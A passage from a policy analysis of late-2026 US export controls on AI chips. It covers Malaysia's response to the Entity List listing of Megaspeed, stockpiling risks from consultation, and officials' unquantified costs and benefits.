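By 24 November, BIS had added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that generally need a licence to receive American technology. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*, reports that Malaysia's investment authority would tell every data centre operator in the country about the listing and advise them not to host the companies, lease them space or provide them with services.

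This advice goes further than the US Entity List, which restricts the supply of goods, software and technology but does not generally forbid landlords from leasing out floor space. Malaysia's government seems to have decided that excluding a few companies completely would protect the rest of the industry with little loss. As recently as 12 November, Johari had said there were no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary.

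The policy could still leave chips unused. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian company YTL. If YTL followed the advice, it would lose a tenant, and the chips would have to go to another owner or sit idle. A Malaysian buyer would need a US licence to take them over, because the five-country requirement also covers transfers within Malaysia, but an American buyer would not need one if the seller met the reporting conditions.

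Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, almost five times the value of the cluster ByteDance planned in Malaysia. It is unclear how many of those chips are still in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed said it took its duties under US export law extremely seriously and was committed to working with the US government.

A blacklist usually disrupts supply less than a country-wide licence, because it names the companies to avoid. But when a listed company is a middleman, the listing can also make others wary of similar companies. A lender that financed a similar cloud company in Singapore may now want to know who uses that company's chips, even if the company has done nothing wrong. Malaysia's trade ministry tried to limit such worries by stating that only two of the listed companies were Malaysian, and that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary had no data centre or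 tenancy in Malaysia.

### Whether consultation would have led to stockpiling

Governments have a good reason not to announce chip controls long in advance, because buyers might order early to avoid them. A long consultation on the five-country licence could have given smugglers time to move more servers through Malaysia or Singapore.

How many servers smugglers could have moved during a 60-day consultation depends on delivery times. In November, new orders for B300 servers were taking 26 to 40 weeks, so a buyer who ordered on the first day would have received nothing before the consultation ended. The greater danger came from servers already in warehouses or near the front of the queue, which smugglers could have bought and redirected quickly.

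The defence is weaker for the limit on rentals, because nobody can store computing time and BIS could have frozen new contracts while it consulted on existing ones.

Much of the surprise was also gone by November. The House had passed its bill in January, and news of possible limits on remote access came out on 31 August, 77 days before BIS announced the rule. Restricted buyers who followed the news therefore had more time to prepare than a 60-day comment period would have given them. But they knew less about the details, and Morrison Foerster writes that the industry had not expected some of the changes. Secrecy may have prevented a rush of shipments to the five countries in particular.

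Officials could also have consulted privately through BIS's technical advisory committees, which have members from industry and can meet in closed session. They might have learned that data centre operators could not easily separate Chinese customers from others across linked sites. But committee members would learn about a rule before their competitors, and foreign neoclouds would probably not take part.

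Fear of stockpiling cannot explain why the summary has no estimates. Officials could have prepared them in secret and published them with the rule, when it would have been too late for anyone to stockpile.

### How well officials supported their decisions

The AI Diffusion Rule had the most explicit reasoning of the three decisions. BIS tied some of its ceilings to the security goal of keeping certain foreign clusters about twelve months behind the most advanced ones. Critics could dispute that goal or the arithmetic, but they had less to check in the 2025 reversal and the 2026 rule. In May 2025 BIS emphasised that the Diffusion Rule burdened companies and offended allies. In November 2026 it imposed new burdens on companies and singled out five countries. In its summary of the new rule, BIS explained the security benefit but did not return to the costs it had complained about before.

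Both the security claims and the economic claims were therefore mostly unquantified. Security benefits are harder to measure, because nobody can observe a weapon or cyberattack that a rule prevented. But officials could have estimated an intermediate result, such as how much compute Chinese developers would lose. Economic harm is easier to estimate, using data on rents, loans and occupancy, and governments can require companies to provide figures that outside researchers cannot get.

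Even public figures allow a rough estimate of the rent that owners could lose. Chinese companies rent about 690,000 H100 equivalents in Southeast Asia, roughly a quarter of the total compute that ChinaTalk estimates they use. At October's H100 price of $2.74 an hour, owners earn about $1.4 billion a month from that capacity. If BIS approved no licences and all of it stood idle for three months, they would lose about $4 billion. If they found new customers within two weeks, they would lose about $0.6 billion. With such an estimate, officials could have argued that a large reduction in China's compute justified a temporary loss of this size, and critics could have disputed the assumptions.

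A fuller estimate would also include future growth in China's remote access to compute. EconoTimes reports that the Institute for Progress projects this access will grow from about 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If access would grow this much without the rule, the rule's security benefit could nearly triple in a year, while some of the costs, such as finding new tenants, occur only once.

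Other US policies could shorten the benefit. In November, President Trump said Nvidia might be able to sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once newer chips had replaced them. A Malaysian provider that took out a five-year loan to buy Blackwell chips could lose its Chinese tenant in 2027 and still be repaying the loan when that tenant can buy the same chips directly.

The result of any such comparison also depends on whose losses a government counts. US agencies normally focus on costs to Americans when they assess a regulation. American cloud companies are exempt from the five-country licence, and customers in the United States may pay lower rents. A rule that costs Malaysian owners and their banks several billion dollars could therefore seem cheap to the US government but expensive to Malaysia's, even if both used the same figures.
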